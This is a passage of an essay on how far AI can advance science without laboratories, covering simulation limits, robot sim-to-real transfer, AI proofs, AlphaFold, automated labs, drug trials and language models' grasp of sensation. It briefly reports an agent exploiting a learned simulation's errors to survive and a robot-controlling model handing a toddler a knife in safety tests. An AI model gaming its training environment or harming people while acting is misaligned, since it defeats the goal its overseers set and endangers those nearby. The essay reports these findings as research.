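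The difficulty is that ψ covers every possible arrangement of the electrons at once. Chemists usually build it from a fixed set of orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of each spin. With n orbitals and n electrons, half of each spin, the number of arrangements is the square of the number of ways to choose n/2 orbitals from n.

| Molecule | Electrons | Arrangements with one orbital per electron |
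|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 | 4 |
| Water | 10 | 63,504 |
| Methanol | 18 | 2.4 billion |
| Ethylene carbonate | 46 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |

Ethylene carbonate is a common solvent in lithium-ion batteries. Each extra pair of electrons multiplies the count by almost 16, and an accurate calculation needs several times as many orbitals as the table allows. No known exact method avoids this exponential growth for molecules in general, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically remove it.

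Chemists therefore approximate. Most calculations on battery materials use density functional theory, which replaces the wavefunction ψ with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, no matter how many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines the lowest energy, but their proof doesn't give the formula for calculating one from the other. Chemists have invented hundreds of approximate formulas, and they decide which to trust partly by comparing the results with measurements.

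Small errors in energy matter a lot because reaction rates depend on them exponentially. If a calculation gets the energy barrier of a reaction wrong by ΔE, it gets the rate wrong by a factor of

exp(ΔE / RT),

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At 25 °C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. An error of 4 kilojoules per mole, which chemists regard as good accuracy, changes the rate fivefold. An error of 20, which is common with the cheaper formulas, changes it about 3,200 times. A side reaction that should take ten years to ruin a cell would then ruin it in a little over a day.

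A sealed AI with the right equation could check some of this without a laboratory. It could solve small molecules almost exactly, see which formulas that need less computation agree with the answers, and perhaps invent better ones. It would be harder to establish whether a formula that works for water also works inside a cracking electrode, because an exact calculation there is far too big for any computer. The AI also couldn't work out from the equation what a real electrode contains. Traces of water, impurities from the mine and tiny cracks left by a factory's rollers all affect how a cell ages, and somebody has to measure them.

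### Does a faster simulation always leave something out?

Kelly also argued in *The AI Cargo Cult*, his 2017 essay for *Wired*, that simulations can run faster than their subjects only because they omit something, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body. He accepted that simplified simulations still help researchers pick out promising ideas.

The numbers support him on battery chemistry. A program that simulates individual atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, to capture their vibrations. Simulating one second of a battery cell's operation therefore takes 10¹⁵ steps. At a thousand steps per second, a respectable speed for a hundred thousand atoms, that takes about 32,000 years. Engineers do simulate ten years of battery use in an afternoon, but they do it by treating the electrode as a continuous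 material rather than individual atoms, and by using rates of wear taken from real cells.

Omissions can also be harmless. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse two centuries away in a fraction of a second, and leaving out nearly everything about the Moon except its size, mass and motion hardly affects the result. A modern computer can run a 1985 video game many times faster than the original console and get every pixel right without simulating the electrons in the console's chips. Kelly anticipates this objection and answers that everything real makes some difference. That may be true, but an engineer only needs to know whether the difference is large enough to change her answer.

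Kelly's claim is therefore close to correct. It doesn't follow that fast simulations are uninformative, only that someone has to find out which of their omissions matter. The sealed AI can check a crude simulation against a more detailed one, if it has one, but it has nothing to check its most detailed simulation against.

### How robots move from simulation to reality

Robotics offers the most evidence about which omissions from a simulation matter, because engineers regularly train robots in simulation and then run them in the real world. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* says that an AI can practise a task in simulation thousands of times faster than a person can in the physical world. It attributes the sim-to-real gap to details such as friction, soft materials and odd lighting.

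Take a robot that has to pick up a half-kilogram cup between two fingers. Engineers first build a model of the robot, the cup and the table, and a neural network practises until it lifts the cup reliably. The grip needed depends on the coefficient of friction μ, which describes how well the fingers hold the surface. Each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ,

where m is the cup's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.8, the fingers have to press with about 3.1 newtons. If the real cup is wet and μ is only 0.3, they need 8.2, so a network that learned the lighter grip drops it.

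Engineers can then vary the simulation at random, a method called domain randomization. In each attempt, the program draws a new friction, mass, lighting and camera position from a wide range. The network can no longer rely on one value, so it may learn to squeeze hard enough for the slipperiest cup, or to detect slipping and tighten its grip. For a network trained under enough different conditions, the real world is just one more variation. OpenAI used this approach to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube without any real data, according to the roboticist behind the blog evjang. The roboticist also describes an alternative, in which an adapter changes the simulated camera images to look real, and reports that the two approaches work about equally well in practice.

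Randomization helps when engineers don't know the exact value of a quantity, as long as the true value lies within the range they simulate. It can't prepare the robot for something they never thought to include. If the handle of the simulated cup can't snap off, varying the cup's friction won't prepare the robot for a real handle that does.

In the last step, engineers correct the network with data from the real robot, usually recordings of a person steering it through the task. *HyperSim* (2026) describes the common method of mixing the two kinds of data. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity that training tries to reduce as

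L = αL(sim) + (1 − α)L(real),

where each L on the right measures how far the network's actions are from the demonstrated ones. With α = 1 the network sees only simulation. With α = 0.9, one training example in ten is real.

The benefit of adding real data varies a good deal. *InstructMove* (2026) used the nine-to-one mixture with 2,000 simulated and 200 real demonstrations. The robot reached the right object in 34 of 50 attempts and lifted it in 18, better than with simulation alone. *Zero-HLM* (2026) found the opposite on a real humanoid. After training on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations, the robot completed the first of three tasks in 11 of 20 attempts, but it did better after training on 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The suggested explanation is that simulated and real camera images still looked too different for the two kinds of data to mix well.

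These results come from very few trials. The standard error of a success rate p after N trials is √(p(1 − p)/N), according to the evjang blog. With a 55 per cent success rate over 20 trials, the true rate could easily be 22 points higher or lower. Reducing that margin to less than 1.5 points takes about 5,000 trials. The need for so many trials is also why the blog's author, who had spent three years on a project that avoided simulation, came to favour it in 2021. Once a robot can do hundreds of things moderately well, testing it properly in the real world takes too long.

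*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) reports a larger effect. A robot trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 52 per cent of the time, and adding about 1,500 simulated ones raised this to 86 per cent. It improved most in situations that the real demonstrations didn't cover. Basing the simulated world on the real one added 18 percentage points on average. This fits the sealed-simulator argument, since the simulation taught more when it included more of the real scene.

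### A simulated humanoid and a car factory

Until recently, engineers trained a separate network for each robot task. General language models can now attempt such tasks directly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

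The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

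The walking is a big change from July, when Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested earlier models on the same type of humanoid (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026). None of those models managed to stand the robot up from a collapsed position. The tests are not directly comparable, however, because Berman and colleagues also found that a model's performance depends heavily on whether it moves the joints itself or sends commands to a ready-made walking program.

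A real robot reportedly did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated one. Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company and its partners tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported a 96 per cent success rate in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), but said Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line.

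The comparison doesn't show that reality is easier than simulation, because the factory robot had one job with a few kinds of rigid part, while the simulated robot had ten jobs in rooms it had never seen. The Google model's results also vary by task. It closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 per cent, according to 智东西's report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Even a 96 per cent success rate may not be enough for a factory. If the figure applies to each bracket separately, the chance of filling a container with 25 brackets without a mistake is 0.96²⁵, or about 36 per cent.

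*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) offers a better comparison because it tested the same model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on twelve sets of simulated tasks and on eight real robots. In simulation, the model succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on several sets. On real robots, it moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one robot and failed to get a plug into a socket in all eleven attempts across three robots.

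Physics explains only part of the difference. In simulation, the model was given demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps, so it could fail and try again. The simulator also paused while the model was computing. On one set of tasks, the standard limits allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, and the model took an average of 55 minutes to compute what to do. On a real humanoid robot, it spent about 90 per cent of each run computing, while motors overheated and a dropped object stayed on the floor.

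The researchers also built a simulated flat that came closer to real use. They told the model only what a resident needed, such as breakfast, gave it no demonstrations and kept the simulation running while it thought. The model watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner when the egg had set, but by the time the burner was off, some 90 seconds later, the egg was charred. The model had not allowed for the time it spent deciding. This weakness could not appear in the earlier simulations because they paused while the model thought.

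### Worlds generated from video

So far the programmers have written the simulator's rules. A learned world model gets its rules from recordings instead. A neural network watches a large amount of video and learns to predict

P(next frame | frames so far, action).

If the recordings include the robot's commands, the network can use them as the actions. With ordinary videos, it has to infer the action that would explain each change between frames. The trained network can then generate a world as an agent acts in it. The agent chooses an action, the network predicts the next frame, and the agent acts again. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that people and agents can explore this way.

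Such a model can contain knowledge that its makers lack. Nobody has to write equations for how a towel folds if the network was trained on recordings of thousands of towels. The data-processing inequality still applies, but the limit is now the information about the world in the recordings rather than what the programmers knew.

A camera doesn't record how hard a hand is pushing, how heavy a box is or how hot a pan is, so a network has to infer these things from how people and objects move. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, says that videos don't even provide people's detailed motions, because it is hard to reconstruct three-dimensional movement from two-dimensional images. Recordings also miss rare events. If a million kitchen videos include no grease fire, the network will probably still generate an outcome when an agent pours water on burning fat, and that outcome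 may look convincing even if it is wrong.

World models can also treat correlation as causation. In recordings from cars, drivers often brake when a pedestrian steps out. A network trained on them might learn this association and generate a pedestrian whenever an agent brakes on an empty road. Training it on recordings in which someone brakes at random times would correct this.

Training an agent inside a learned simulation can also reward it for exploiting the simulation's errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a neural network's simulation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In one version, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from throwing any. It survived for about 2,000 steps in the simulation but only about 200 in the real game, no better than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the simulation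 more unpredictable, the trick stopped working and the agent did much better in the real game.

Engineers can correct a learned world model with a little new data if they know where it is wrong. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) trained a world model in one simulation and adjusted it to a second, in which the robot's measurements were slightly off. With ten expert demonstrations from the second simulation, the robot opened a cabinet 42 per cent of the time, and with a hundred, 62 per cent. The first ten demonstrations therefore contributed more than the next ninety, though they came from an expert who had already met the new conditions.

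### What survives the move

Knowledge that doesn't depend on the simulator's physics transfers best to the real world. A proof, a sorting method or a plan for running the fewest experiments is as good there as in the simulation. So is a solution of Schrödinger's equation for a small molecule, because the simulator's makers knew the physical law that applies.

Physical skills learned in simulation carry over to a real robot when small errors don't matter or the robot can correct them. A hand that closes a centimetre too far to the left can usually still grasp a cup, but a plug that is a millimetre off won't go in. In *InstructMove*, the robot reached its target almost twice as often as it lifted it, probably because reaching depends mostly on geometry, while lifting also depends on contact. A better view can help a robot correct its errors. GPT-6-Astra failed to put a flower into a vase with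 a one-armed robot whose camera didn't show the opening. With a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the vase, then put the flower in.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that a system will recognise when the rule applies. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be different. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings.

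An AI confined to a simulation lacks any facts that nobody put into the simulation, such as the rate of an unmeasured reaction, the layout of an actual factory or the way a new material wears. It can prepare for these gaps by designing many batteries that would each work under a different assumption, which is a kind of domain randomization for chemistry. Someone outside would then have to build the batteries and see which ones last. A mistake about how a battery ages can take ten years to show, whereas a robot's bad grip shows as soon as it drops a cup.

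## What AI has discovered with and without laboratories

A computer can check a whole mathematical proof without a physical experiment, so a false step can show up even sooner than a robot's bad grip. Kelly thought that missing measurements would hold AI back. If he was right, AI should have discovered the most in mathematics, which needs no measurements; less in fields where people have already measured a lot; and the least in fields that still need new measurements. AI's record up to late 2026 mostly fits that order.

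### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function that, for numbers s above 1, is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Under the hypothesis, every zero of the function has a real part of ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would tightly limit how much the number of primes below any large number can differ from a known estimate.

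Computers have checked about ten trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function without finding an exception to the Riemann hypothesis. That would settle the matter in a laboratory science, but a mathematical conjecture can hold in every case checked and still be false. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured a limit on a sum related to the primes. The limit holds for every number anyone has tried, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails for some larger number that no one has reached by calculation.

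Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it meets four conditions:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement, and not something that merely resembles it.
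- Every step is logically valid.

People have to judge the first condition, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Programs can check the rest. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Programs that check proofs can be faulty, so mathematicians, like laboratory scientists, have to check that their instruments work, but they can do it with more mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a spike of bugs turned up in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Breitner then built a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

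MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No readable version of the proof exists. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Anyone who only needs the result can rely on it now, but a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere still has to find out why it works.

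Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about what arithmetic cannot do quickly. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, these are ad − bc and ad + bc. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works through the 3 × 3 table of the numbers 1 to 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

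Written out in full, both formulas have n! terms for an n × n table, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations at that size. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof requires at least

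exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations for large tables, where c is some positive constant. A shortcut would need at most n^k operations for some fixed k, and n^k equals exp(k log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, no such shortcut exists. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound.

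Like the Riemann proof, this knowledge could not have come from testing, since nobody can try every possible method. But such knowledge doesn't necessarily advance technology much. Aaronson also reports a new way to find the links of lowest total weight that connect a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the result, and say that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. The problem had been open for decades, but the best earlier method was slower only by a factor of less than five for any network that could physically exist, so few engineers will notice the difference.

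### What AlphaFold took from fifty years of measurement

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Physicists know the laws that govern the folding, but simulating it atom by atom takes far too long for most proteins. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, avoided the simulation by learning from shapes that people had already measured.

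Measuring a protein's structure can take months or years. In the most common method, a researcher grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and works out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, opened in 1971 with seven. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the archive. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion.

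AlphaFold also uses the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Positions that keep changing together are therefore probably close. The network learned from the measured structures how to turn many such hints into coordinates.

The main test was a competition in which organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score is

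GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström of the measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. AlphaFold's median in 2020 was 92.4. By 2022 its makers had published more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand for each one that people had measured for its training.

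AlphaFold is the best evidence that an AI can get far more out of old measurements than people had, but its failures largely reflect the limits of that data. Its accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. Among human proteins, it was confident about the position of only 58 per cent of amino acids, and many of the others belong to floppy stretches with no fixed shape. A mutation that makes a protein fall apart may hardly change the predicted structure.

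Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two shapes. They reported in 2024 that the programs succeeded on 35 per cent of those probably in the training data, but on only one of seven that were not. Crystals mostly capture proteins that hold still, so the archive of known structures contains few examples of how one shape turns into another.

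An AI designing batteries would have less data to learn from than AlphaFold had. Journals required biologists to deposit their protein structures, and everyone used the same kind of coordinates. But battery companies keep much of their data on ageing private, and laboratories charge and discharge their cells in different ways. An AI could be as capable as AlphaFold and have read every battery paper, yet still lack a comparable archive.

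### Robots at the bench

GPT-5's work with Ginkgo Bioworks produced new measurements. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost of making a fluorescent test protein fell 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram. The project's six rounds of experiments covered 29,527 of its roughly 36,000 mixtures.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the protein it yields:

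- Earlier recipe: $1,676 per litre ÷ 2.4 grams per litre ≈ $698 per gram.
- New recipe: $1,283 per litre ÷ 3.04 grams per litre ≈ $422 per gram.

Each litre of the mixture became cheaper and yielded 27 per cent more protein. According to the published figures, about five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which had made up more than 90 per cent of the earlier recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard protocol put the same amount of both in every well, so GPT-5 apparently did not decide to use less of them. It chose the other ingredients, including salts and sugars, and had to get more protein from the smaller amounts of extract and DNA.

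It is hard to say how much of the higher yield is due to GPT-5. The results jumped in the fourth round, just after Ginkgo's staff had switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract, and the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a report on the earlier recipe. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes, though running some of GPT-5's third-round recipes again with the new extract would have helped. The figures for the earlier recipe also come from another laboratory's publication, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gain.

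The "autonomous lab" also relied on manual work. The $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes, which the team prepared by hand. The same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it. The recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, only six reached an amount visible in a standard test.

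The protein reaction usually took 20 hours, so six successive rounds required five days of waiting. The project took six months, and most of that time went to work other than the chemistry, including running hundreds of plates through shared machines, finding new ingredients and repairing the procedure. Faster thinking would not have removed much of that work, but more robots and better preparation might have.

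CRESt, a 2025 system built by Ju Li's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined language models with robots to look for a better fuel-cell catalyst. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Cameras monitored the experiments. When results would not repeat, the models generated possible explanations, such as a sample that had shifted by a millimetre, but people still did most of the debugging.

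Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University changed how its robots take measurements. Earlier systems of this kind mixed chemicals in a thin tube, waited up to an hour for the reaction to settle, and then took one reading. The new system varies the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, and it collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. *Think Twice* expresses the hope that cleverer experiments would bring this kind of gain, though here the idea came from the researchers, not an AI.

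An older case shows that an automated laboratory can make and measure a real material but still misidentify it. In November 2023 Gerbrand Ceder's group in Berkeley reported that its A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Software identified the products by comparing their X-ray patterns with computer predictions. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In most of the products, two elements probably shared positions at random, which made them materials that chemists already knew.

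### Choosing the next experiment

An AI that chose its experiments better would need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in 20 language models, though only with experiments that run on a computer. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing better training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote the program and ran it on a single AI processor, and the model read the results before choosing the next experiment. Each attempt had 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

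To compare a model with the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever did worse and calculate

compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach that score) / (model's hours to reach it).

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier among leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

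The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period. Recent models have mostly improved by reaching good results sooner. The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found no components new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either.

A factor of 2.3 would cut five years of making and testing battery cells to a little over two. It may not carry over to batteries, because the tasks have a precise scoring method, little random variation and results that usually take under ten minutes to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

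Random variation might do more damage. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a habit that could waste experiments in a real laboratory. On some of Ginkgo's early plates, the spread among copies of the same mixture was more than 40 per cent of their average, so an experimenter who trusted single results would have spent much of the next round following up differences caused by chance.

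Models also seem fairly poor at judging a plan before it is carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement among researchers. In the protein project, another language model played a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs in the first three rounds. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. These results weaken the case for replacing experiments with more thinking, though a better judge might do better.

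### Skills that nobody wrote down

Even a well-chosen experiment needs someone or something able to perform it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of what they learned was missing from the papers because nobody had realised that it mattered, such as how short a certain wire had to be. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but not fully put into words.

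A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models can help beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of standard biology procedures over several weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did slightly better on most of the individual procedures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

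Both groups could read whatever people had written, yet over 90 per cent of each group failed. Reading was therefore not enough for most beginners in the time they had, and having a model explain the same material helped little. The trial is weaker evidence about models from late 2026, or about a model that watches the work through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen.

An automated laboratory avoids part of the problem, because its staff turn their skill into machine settings. When GPT-5's early results varied widely, people at Ginkgo tested the ingredients by hand and found that some were coming out of solution or were too concentrated for the machines to dispense accurately. After they diluted some solutions and replaced one of the sugars, the typical spread between copies fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5 did not have to learn how to handle sticky liquids. But someone has to do this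 work again for each new kind of experiment.

### One drug from computer to patients

Drug development begins with records and calculation and ends with years of measurements on people. The drug rentosertib shows where AI saves time in this process. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One AI system picked the protein TNIK as the target, and another proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of these molecules, while a conventional project may go through thousands.

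The table compares the drug's dates with the average durations that Steven Paul and colleagues used in a 2010 model of the drug industry.

| Stage | Average | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| From target to a molecule worth developing | 4.5 years | About 1.5 years, to February 2021 |
| Safety tests before the main human trials | 1 year | 1 year, to February 2022 |
| Phases 1 and 2, in people | 4 years | 2.75 years, to first results from a small phase 2a trial in November 2024 |
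| Phase 3 and approval | 4 years | Still ahead at that point |

Most of the time was saved before human trials began. Preparation for those trials took the usual year. The trials themselves look quicker than average, but phase 2a is only the first and smaller part of phase 2. It mainly tested safety, in 71 patients in China who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 among the 17 on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were so small that a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages.

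If AI saved the same three years on an average drug but no time afterwards, getting from target to approval would take 10.5 years instead of 13.5. AI could help more by choosing drugs that work, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A single drug can't show whether AI chooses better.

### Whether people or capabilities set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would then become the obstacle, because regulations and safety risks make them slow. They then ask how regulators could work differently and what prevents more testing by computer.

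Rentosertib fits this view well, and so does the protein project, in which 20-hour reactions took up six months. Kapoor and colleagues are less fair to their opponents. They describe a "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will simply overcome such obstacles, and link to Amodei's 2024 essay as an example, although Amodei takes the obstacles seriously there.

The November proofs show that people can also adapt within a day. Dozens of volunteers had compiled and checked the Riemann proof by 21 November, without a journal or even a readable paper. They could do this because the proof came with a test that was easy to run and conclusive. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with such a test and open-ended ones. In their own evaluation, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The need for measurements is therefore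 only part of what separates mathematics from other fields. An AI researcher can run an experiment on a computer in an hour and still have no quick way to tell whether it was worth running.

The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues builds on Amodei's point that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The usual rule for the number of patients in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²,

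where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. The 16 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual five per cent level of significance. If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If it is half, 64 are enough, and if it is equal, 16. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the trial to a quarter of its size, with no change in the rules. What looks like a slow institution may partly be a sensible response to weak drugs, and better AI could change it.

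The reply holds for benefits but not for rare harms. However well a drug works, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Computer testing could reduce that number if earlier studies had measured how the side effect arises, but for a new kind of drug they often have not.

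## Whether human experience can be known without having it

Patients in a drug trial also report nausea, pain and tiredness, which researchers can learn about only by asking. A language model has been trained on many such reports but has never felt sick or tired. Psychologists test how much it has learned from them by asking models and people the same questions, mostly about single words.

### Smelling a flower and moving the torso

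How strongly do you experience a flower by smelling it? How strongly do you experience it through movements of your torso? Thousands of people had already answered questions like these in two large surveys, and Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put them to four language models. The surveys had 4,442 words in common and covered:

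- seven questions that do not ask directly about the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is
- six questions about sensing, which cover sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body
- five questions about moving different parts of the body.

The models at first answered that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word. The models therefore had to predict human experience, whereas the people in the study had described their own. Predicting human experience is closer to what a battery company would want from an AI.

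For each question, Xu and colleagues averaged a model's four sets of answers, averaged the people's answers, and compared the order in which the two ranked the words. Without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. It equals 1 if the two orders are identical and is about 0 if they are unrelated.

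GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.91 for ease of imagining, but only 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. All four models did significantly worse on the questions about the senses and movement, taken together, than on the other questions. The two groups overlap, however, since GPT-4 reached only 0.64 for how exciting a word is.

The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. A model passed if they found no evidence that it did. The four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory questions (seven questions for each model), 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six passes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. On touch, sight and movements of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individuals slightly more than they agreed with each other. This test is easier to pass than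 one based on agreement with an average, because two individuals' ratings differ partly by chance. Still, GPT-4 passed on 13 of the 18 questions, which is better than the paper's title suggests.

A word's meaning also depends on how its features combine. Pasta and roses both have a smell, but pasta is much more like noodles. So Xu and colleagues calculated how far apart each pair of words was across all the questions in a group, and compared the models' distances with people's. Movement was clearly the hardest group only for OpenAI's two models. Their agreement with people was about 0.21 lower for movement than for the non-sensory questions, but only about 0.02 lower for the senses. Google's two models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

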